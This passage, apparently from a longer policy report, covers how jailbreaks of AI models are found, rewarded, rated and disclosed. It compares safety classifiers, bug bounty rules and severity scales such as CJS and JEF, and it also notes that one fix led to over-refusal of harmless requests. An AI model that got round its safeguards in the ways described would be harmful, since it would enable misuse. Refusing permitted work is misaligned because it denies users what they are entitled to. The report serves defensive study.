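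Young tried to measure the effect on ten openly available safety classifiers from companies and institutes including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Each classifier was run once on each of 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new, to test whether it would block them. The best classifier overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard‑8B, was right about 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. All nine classifiers for which Young gives both figures did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

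Some of those gaps partly reflect the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two groups. Young's totals imply that the public group contained 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new group contained 135 harmful and only 10 harmless. A classifier that hardly ever blocks anything would therefore do much better on the public group, even if it had never seen those prompts. The same totals also allow a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each classifier caught. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how it handled the ten harmless new prompts.

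| Classifier | Right on public prompts | Right on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard‑8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard‑7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite‑Guardian‑3.3‑8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite‑Guardian‑3.2‑5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard‑3‑8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

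The three classifiers that did best on public prompts were much worse at catching new ones. For LlamaGuard‑3‑8B, however, the published gap of 26 points almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. It missed most harmful prompts, both public and new, and its score also counted the harmless conversations it let through.

Even the large gaps do not show that the classifiers had memorised public prompts, and Young acknowledges other possible explanations. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while most of the new ones are disguised as business or research questions, and some are hard to call harmful at all. One category includes a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. The classifiers let through 88% of the prompts in that category, and Young counted these as failures, but a developer with a different policy might count many of them as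 correct decisions.

There were also few new prompts, so the margin of error is about eight points. The prompts came from the same study in which they were expected to succeed. Young tested only single messages in English and left out commercial classifiers, whose terms of service restrict such attacks.

A better comparison would keep the requests and techniques the same and change only the wording. F5 reports a similar comparison, in which language models resisted public attacks substantially better than fresh variations of them. This is more direct evidence of overfitting to public prompts, but F5 gives no figures and sells security testing.

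Public prompts can also keep working for years. Young's set included jailbreaks that users had shared online in 2022 and 2023, and on average the classifiers let 46% of them through. A low score on public prompts is a serious warning, because an attacker only has to copy and paste them. A high score is little evidence of how well a classifier would handle new attacks.

### How reward programmes define a duplicate

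Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. These programmes need a rule for duplicates so that they don't pay several people for the same discovery. Under its May 2026 rules for software flaws, Anthropic pays only for the first report that its staff can reproduce, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. It has also warned that it may close some reports about its coding tool as duplicates because a fix already under way should cover them.

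This works for software because engineers can often trace several failures to one faulty piece of code. A jailbroken model rarely has such a specific fault to repair. Brown and Jaycox say that Google left jailbreaks out of its programme partly because duplicates are hard to identify and any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google still excluded them when it launched a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, but encouraged people to report them by other means.

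Anthropic and OpenAI also exclude jailbreaks from their general programmes but pay for some of them in separate ones.

| Programme | Jailbreaks that can earn a reward | Rule on novelty or duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software security | None | Pays for the first reproducible report, and once per underlying issue |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal ones that extract detailed answers about biological threats | The jailbreak must be "novel" |
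| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None in general | Excludes answers that a search engine easily finds |
| OpenAI, biology programme | Universal ones that pass a set biology challenge | The GPT‑5.5 round reserved the full reward for the first |
| Google, AI products | None | Rewards the first reporter and excludes issues already known |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each novel, universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are. The published rules do not define "novel", and Anthropic decides at its discretion what earns a reward, so a tester who applies a known technique to a new subject can't tell in advance whether it will qualify. The programme is also meant for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, but the reward is for novel ones. Anyone who notices an old prompt working again therefore has little financial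 reason to report it, even though public techniques are the easiest for attackers to obtain. Since the return of Fable 5, Anthropic has also invited reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes.

OpenAI (2025) offered a biology reward of $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT‑5 to answer all ten of its questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the questions to five, reserved the full reward for a single prompt, and left rewards for lesser results to the company's discretion. The prompt had to work in a new conversation without triggering moderation. These terms make sense if the greatest danger is a prompt that anyone can paste, but they give testers little reason to study attacks that spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking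 requests.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, raised the reward to $50,000 and announced that only GPT‑5.6 would remain in scope after 27 July. After that date, a jailbreak that worked only on GPT‑5.5 earned nothing, even if many people still used that model. An exceptional software flaw can earn much more, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, so a researcher who can find both jailbreaks and software flaws may prefer to look for the latter.

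Reliability thresholds also shape what testers report. For indirect prompt injection against AI agents, OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. This saves reviewers from investigating flukes, which Brown and Jaycox describe as a burden, because a reviewer who can't reproduce a report doesn't know whether the report is wrong or the attack just needs a hundred tries. But an attack that works 10% of the time fails OpenAI's test, even though an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed. A tester who finds such an attack has to make it more reliable or give up the reward.

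Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* have excluded harms already possible with other tools, such as answers available online. Like OpenAI's exclusion of easily found information, this discourages trivial submissions. It can also discourage testers from reporting a real safeguard failure that they demonstrated with a harmless answer. To be paid, testers have to demonstrate the failure on something more dangerous, which is one reason to give vetted people a fixed set of questions.

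Confidentiality makes it harder to establish whether a technique is new. Anthropic bars participants in its model safety programme from disclosing any jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. OpenAI's biology programme also requires a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy keeps working prompts away from attackers, but it also means that a tester may spend weeks rediscovering a technique the company already knows, and that another company may not hear of a technique that works on its own models. For software flaws, by contrast, Anthropic explicitly allows researchers to report similar problems to other organisations. Brown and Jaycox describe Google's policy as buying "bugs, not silence", though Google asks for time to fix the bugs before anyone publishes.

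Paying only the first reporter also discourages duplicate reports, which can help a company estimate how many techniques remain undiscovered. Suppose two testers work independently, one finds 20 techniques, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second tester has found half of the first tester's techniques, which suggests that 15 is about half of all there are to find. The total would then be about 30, of which the two have found 25. If only one technique had appeared on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of about 300. The estimate is usually too low, because some techniques are easier to find and so tend to appear on both lists. Even a rough estimate might be worth a small payment for duplicates, provided the company records who found what independently.

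## How jailbreaks are rated for severity and reported

After a red team confirms a jailbreak and checks whether it is new, someone has to decide how urgent it is. Developers can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because there will always be more. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. A severity rating is meant to measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and what an attacker would gain from it, neither of which the proof addresses.

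During the dispute over Fable 5, the government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for rating Amazon's finding. At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks when users get past a model's restrictions.

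### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes. The table gives numbers only where Anthropic's description of an axis includes them.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do as much | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4) |
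| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does the technique work? | Only one software flaw (0) | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) | Already public, or nearly as easy to find (full score) |

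The sum of the scores gives an initial level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is much worse when combined with other unfixed weaknesses.

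Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. An answer that would speed up an expert hacker scores high for capability gain even if eliciting it takes expert prompting, which would lower the score for ease of weaponization.

Retries take little effort when a short program can send the same prompt hundreds of times. Reviewers should therefore lower a jailbreak's severity score for needing retries only if somebody has to check the answers by hand, or if the provider would probably close the account before an attempt worked.

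### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

A jailbreak's severity rating can change even when the model's behaviour stays the same. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because the capability gain is now zero.

This result depends on the stop rule. Suppose, with invented scores, that the 2021 jailbreak got 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it finds only this flaw, 2 for ease of weaponization, and 0 for discoverability because the reporter kept it secret, for a total of 6. The technique is now public, so discoverability has risen to 4, while capability gain has fallen to 0. Without the stop rule, the total would still be 6, and the jailbreak would be rated as severe as it was in 2021 even though it is now useless.

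In 2021 the jailbreak might also deserve a higher level than its total score gives it. A technique that finds only one flaw scores zero for breadth, even if many computers have that flaw. Anthropic allows for this by including a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software among its examples of outputs that justify a higher level.

The example also implies that the ban on lowering a level applies only within one assessment, since a later assessment that compares against newer tools can reach a lower level. A lower level is reasonable for a flaw that defenders have had years to patch. But a moving baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls "risk creep". Suppose eight models are released one after another, and each, when jailbroken, raises novices' attack success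 rate by five percentage points over the best earlier tool. Each jailbreak looks minor, but together the eight raise the rate by 40 points.

The Forum, an association of AI developers, considers the choice of baseline an open question. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while competitors with weaker safeguards carry on. Reviewers could report the gain over both today's tools and those available on a fixed date, which would at least show any gradual shift in the baseline.

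### Whether the scores can be added

Capability gain and discoverability are such different things that adding them may seem arbitrary. The best defence is that the scores behave like logarithms. As a rough model, suppose

expected harm = harm per attack × number of targets × number of attackers

Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, adding the points gives the logarithm of the expected harm if each extra point multiplies one of these factors by a fixed amount. This fits Anthropic's intention that the levels rise exponentially. It also explains why capability gain needs a stop rule. If the jailbreak adds no harm, the product is zero, and zero has no logarithm, so no ordinary score can represent it. A breadth score of zero, however, only means that the technique works on one flaw.

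This defence works only if a point on each axis multiplies the harm by about the same amount, and checking that would require records of real attacks. Even then, jailbreaks with equal totals can need different responses. If a jailbreak greatly helps expert attackers but is known only to a trusted reporter, the developer has time to build a careful fix. If it gives modest help but is widely shared on social media, the developer has to block it quickly, even if the block is crude. Publishing the four scores along with the level would preserve the information needed to tell these cases apart.

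Discoverability also depends on what the reporter does. The score is zero while a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential and rises if the reporter publishes it, even though the model has not changed. This is a sensible way to measure present danger, but it means that a confidentiality agreement can lower the rating of the developer's own failure. Secrecy also doesn't prevent others from finding the technique themselves, and if the reporter found it in an afternoon, reviewers should assume that others can too.

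### Who does the scoring

A common scale will settle few disputes if reviewers rate the same jailbreak differently. Capability gain is probably the hardest axis to agree on. When nine reviewers rated answers for the MLCommons benchmark, their agreement score was 0.88 on whether an answer was a violation but only 0.63 on how much usable help it gave.

If two reviewers' scores typically differ by one point on each axis, and the differences are independent, their totals will typically differ by about two points. The most important disagreement is between 0 and 1 for capability gain. One reviewer may give a 0 because a weaker model can find the same flaw, while another gives a 1 because the weaker model finds it only once in 50 attempts. Anthropic and its partners could test the scale by giving the same 20 reports to reviewers from several companies and agencies and comparing the levels the reviewers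 choose before they discuss the reports.

Developers may not lower the level set by the total, but they can still give low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity. A developer that chooses the comparison models, as Anthropic did with Amazon's finding, can also end the scoring at CJS-0 by showing that weaker models do the same thing.

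### What other scales measure

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Software companies, security teams and regulators have used CVSS as a shared way to describe severity for nearly two decades, but the newsletter Resilient Cyber considers it a poor guide to what to fix first. A CVSS score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. The newsletter cites research in which using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix worked no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Organisations that use it can reportedly reduce their risk as much as with CVSS while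 doing an eighth of the repair work.

Companies that run closed models are well placed to avoid this problem because they can search their stored conversations for a reported technique, whereas software makers often can't see attacks on their customers' machines. If an AI company finds that others are already using the technique, it should act sooner than it would based on the severity level alone.

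The danger also depends on what the model can do in a particular setting. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that has autonomous access to a company's live systems. In the bakery example, the story technique reveals a recipe, but if the assistant could also pay suppliers, the same technique might do much more damage. CJS rates what a jailbreak offers attackers in general, so a company that builds on the model still has to assess its own risk.

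0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses a formula that measures how widely a technique works. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the JEF score is

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.30 × *S* + 0.30 × *F*)

where *V* is the share of AI companies affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of forbidden subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and *F* the average fidelity of the answers. 0DIN gives the example of a technique that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%. It scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24), or 6.95.

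Counting the affected companies and models is easier than judging capability gain. But JEF does not account for what the attacker could get elsewhere, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell would score the same today as in 2021 if it affected the same share of models. It also gives little weight to a weakness in one exceptional model. A technique that works perfectly on every subject, but on only one of the ten models, scores 6.65. If that model is the only one that can do an expert attacker's work, the technique may be far more dangerous than 0DIN's example. Wide reach can also make up for bad answers. A technique that affects every company, model and subject has 7 points before the fidelity term is added, so anyone who uses the formula also needs a minimum standard for the answers.

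A technique that works on every company's models scores higher on JEF but could score lower for capability gain on the CJS scale. This could happen if reviewers compare the jailbroken model with others that the same technique has unblocked. They can avoid it by comparing the jailbroken model with what other models do without a jailbreak.

In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (June 2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed rating jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. The paper appeared a few days before Anthropic's draft. The table shows roughly how these four axes correspond to the parts of the CJS and JEF scales.

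| Feature of the jailbreak | CJS | CNAS | JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what it unblocks | Capability gain | Unlocks | – |
| Quality of the answers | Part of capability gain | – | Fidelity |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Breadth | Universality | Subjects |
| Range of companies and models | – | – | Companies and models |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Part of diffusion | – |
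| Number of people who can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | – |
| Length of the task it survives | – | Depth | – |

It is also useful to rate a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for one answer or lasts through a conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend the jailbreak to agentic work. A developer would want to know a jailbreak's depth because an attack on a computer network can take many steps.

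Raters can also keep the scores separate. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend scoring the user's request and the model's response, then reading the two scores together. This would distinguish a harmless answer to a dangerous request from a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking one, a difference that a single total could hide. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. None of the scales in the table measures such refusals.

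Their test results are also relevant to capability gain. On 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time. Attackers can therefore already get many such answers without a closed model. But this shows only that the open model complies more often. A jailbroken closed model may still provide a large gain if its answers are much better.

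### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft.

The proposal also comes from an industry body rather than a single developer. A shared system could prevent what Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome, in which every laboratory and regulator has its own incompatible scale. It would do less to make ratings independent, because the companies whose models are under review would still set the standard. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its executive director, Meserole (2026), describes it as industry-supported in *The AI Security Landscape*.

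The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer that a body with wider participation maintain the scale. It suggests OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The other founding members include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also people from government agencies, banks and universities. Having outsiders score individual jailbreaks would do more to prevent self-serving ratings than moving the scale to another organisation.

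### Use outside cybersecurity

Anthropic designed its scale for cyberattacks, and parts of it do not carry over to other harms. *SceneJailEval*, a framework for judging jailbreaks, illustrates the general problem: an answer's truthfulness matters for some kinds of harm but is irrelevant to hate speech. Capability gain has a similar limit, because most people can write abuse without a model's help. A jailbreak that produces abuse might therefore score zero and stop at CJS-0, even though the developer has good reasons to prevent it.

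The scale fits biological weapons better, because reviewers can still ask whether an answer would help an expert. But ease of weaponization measures the effort of getting a working attack out of the model. Even with a prompt that works on the first try, an attacker who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

The Log4Shell example also applies less well to biology. Defenders can patch a software flaw once it becomes public, so the danger tends to fall along with the capability gain. If instructions for making a pathogen become public, a jailbreak that reveals them adds less than before, but there is no equivalent patch for people, so a rating of zero would be correct for the jailbreak but could still mislead a reader about the danger.

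### From a report to a fix

Suppose a customer tells the bakery owner that asking the assistant about an order for 1,000 cakes reveals the amount of ginger. The owner repeats the prompt to confirm the result and stores the prompts and answers. The owner then rates the problem's severity, which determines whether to switch off the assistant, block all questions about bulk orders for a day, or leave the assistant running while preparing a better fix. After the fix, the owner tests the saved prompt, some variations and some ordinary bulk orders. The owner should also ask the customer to try again, since the customer knows the technique and has no incentive to call the problem fixed. The owner then warns other chains whose assistants may have the same weakness, and agrees with the customer on what to publish and when.

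Software security has long worked in much the same way. Researchers report a flaw privately and give the company a limited time, often a few months, to fix it before they publish, so no company can suppress a finding indefinitely. During this embargo, researchers can still warn others who are affected. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has helped researchers and companies coordinate such fixes since 1988.

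Jailbreaks are harder to handle because a fix can be partial. Even one that blocks 99% of attempts may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. The developer and the reporter should therefore agree in advance on how many attempts, and which variations, the repaired model has to withstand. Otherwise they may still be arguing over whether the problem is fixed when the embargo ends.

A technique may work on models from several companies, so an embargo with one company does not protect the others. No embargo can last until every copy of an open model is safe. Publishing only a general description reduces the danger but, as *Jailbreak Foundry* showed, does not remove it.

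A jailbreaker might publicly announce a universal jailbreak but withhold the prompt. This denies attackers a ready-made tool, though they learn that searching for one is worthwhile. Outsiders can't confirm the claim or score the jailbreak's capability gain without seeing some of the model's answers. The jailbreaker could let the developer or an independent reviewer test the prompt privately, and could publish a hash of it as a record.

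### Where reporting breaks down

Many reports never reach the confirmation stage. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at the address the company gives for such reports. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

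Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's built-in reporting tools. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and can't track the report. They can also file a legal complaint about the content, but the form does not guarantee any action. Neither tool lets users describe the technique that produced an answer, and a developer needs that description to block other uses of the technique.

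By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had found only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons could be reported only through the confidential reward programmes. It was unclear whether someone who reported a universal jailbreak to one company could legally tell other companies whose models it also affected.

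Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on Anthropic after the export controls. Another possible reason is that publishing a method for extracting biological weapons instructions could do more lasting harm. That would justify withholding the prompts and answers, but it would hardly justify a ban on telling another developer that its model has the same weakness.

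Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and has personal contacts at the companies. Even so, Gleave finds that developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. Both authors work in organisations that might benefit from better-funded outside testing, but others can easily check their account of the missing channels.

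Reports from outsiders have practical value. FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed candidates included no universal jailbreak of GPT‑5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. A researcher with no acceptable way to report such a finding may post it online, keep it secret or sell it.

### Why developers are cautious

The strongest reason for confidentiality is that attackers could use a published jailbreak before the developer has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to agreements that remain in force after the fix, when secrecy does more for the developer's reputation than for public safety. However, if a fix covers only the reported wording, publishing the technique could still help attackers find a variation that works.

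Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports them, since it blocked nearly all uses of Amazon's technique in under three weeks, but the fix also caused more refusals of harmless programming requests. Both sides may be right, because a developer can sometimes block a technique quickly, but doing so without inconveniencing honest users can take longer. Even when a fix will be slow, the developer can't start on it until it knows about the problem.

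Developers may also worry about lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's record of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to ignore reports. They mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though OpenAI later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but it is weak evidence that any company ignores reports for this reason. Ignoring a report also gives a company little legal protection if the researcher has kept a copy of the email, which could be used to show that the company was warned.

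### Proposed remedies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately. Confidentiality agreements should protect full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements should also let researchers report jailbreaks to governments and other affected companies. Developers should publish their severity rubrics and ideally allow appeals to an independent expert. They should accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm, and routinely share data on jailbreaks with one another.

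The appeal would most directly address self-serving ratings. A developer could still overrule the expert, but only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics. A company that regularly overruled its reviewers would then have to explain why. Data sharing already has a basis in an information-sharing agreement from March 2025, recorded in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

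In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would receive reports, rate them consistently, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and pay researchers from a fund supplied by the companies. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. The repair times would help show whether Google is right about how hard jailbreaks are to fix.

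A clearinghouse would also hold many working jailbreaks in one place, making it a valuable target for thieves, and it would have little power over companies that refused to take part. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026 by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities, is an early version of part of the idea. It sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process, but it too depends on developers choosing to respond.

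CNAS proposes that government take the central role, with CAISI and the NSA running a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, test them on models from across the industry, rate the severity and coordinate the response. The response would depend on the rating and could range from patching the jailbreak to restricting the model to verified users or withdrawing it. If a jailbreak made cyberattacks easier, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

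In the Fable 5 dispute, such a process could have let officials make their own comparison with other models before they acted, but it would need many skilled people, and both agencies reportedly lacked them. The agencies could start with the reports most likely to justify withdrawing a model, because an independent check matters most for those.

CNAS also proposes monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because this can change quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of red teaming had produced no universal jailbreak of a system with its new defences. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack that needs only the target's external responses. In April it found a universal jailbreak of GPT‑5.5 within six hours.

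The two proposals differ most over who decides when the public learns about a jailbreak. Under CNAS's plan, the government would authorise disclosure. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's, the researcher could publish after an embargo that allows a reasonable time for a fix. Government control offers more protection when a technique still works on other models, but officials could keep an embarrassing finding secret indefinitely, as companies can under some of their current agreements. A deadline that officials could extend only by giving reasons to an independent reviewer would reduce that risk.
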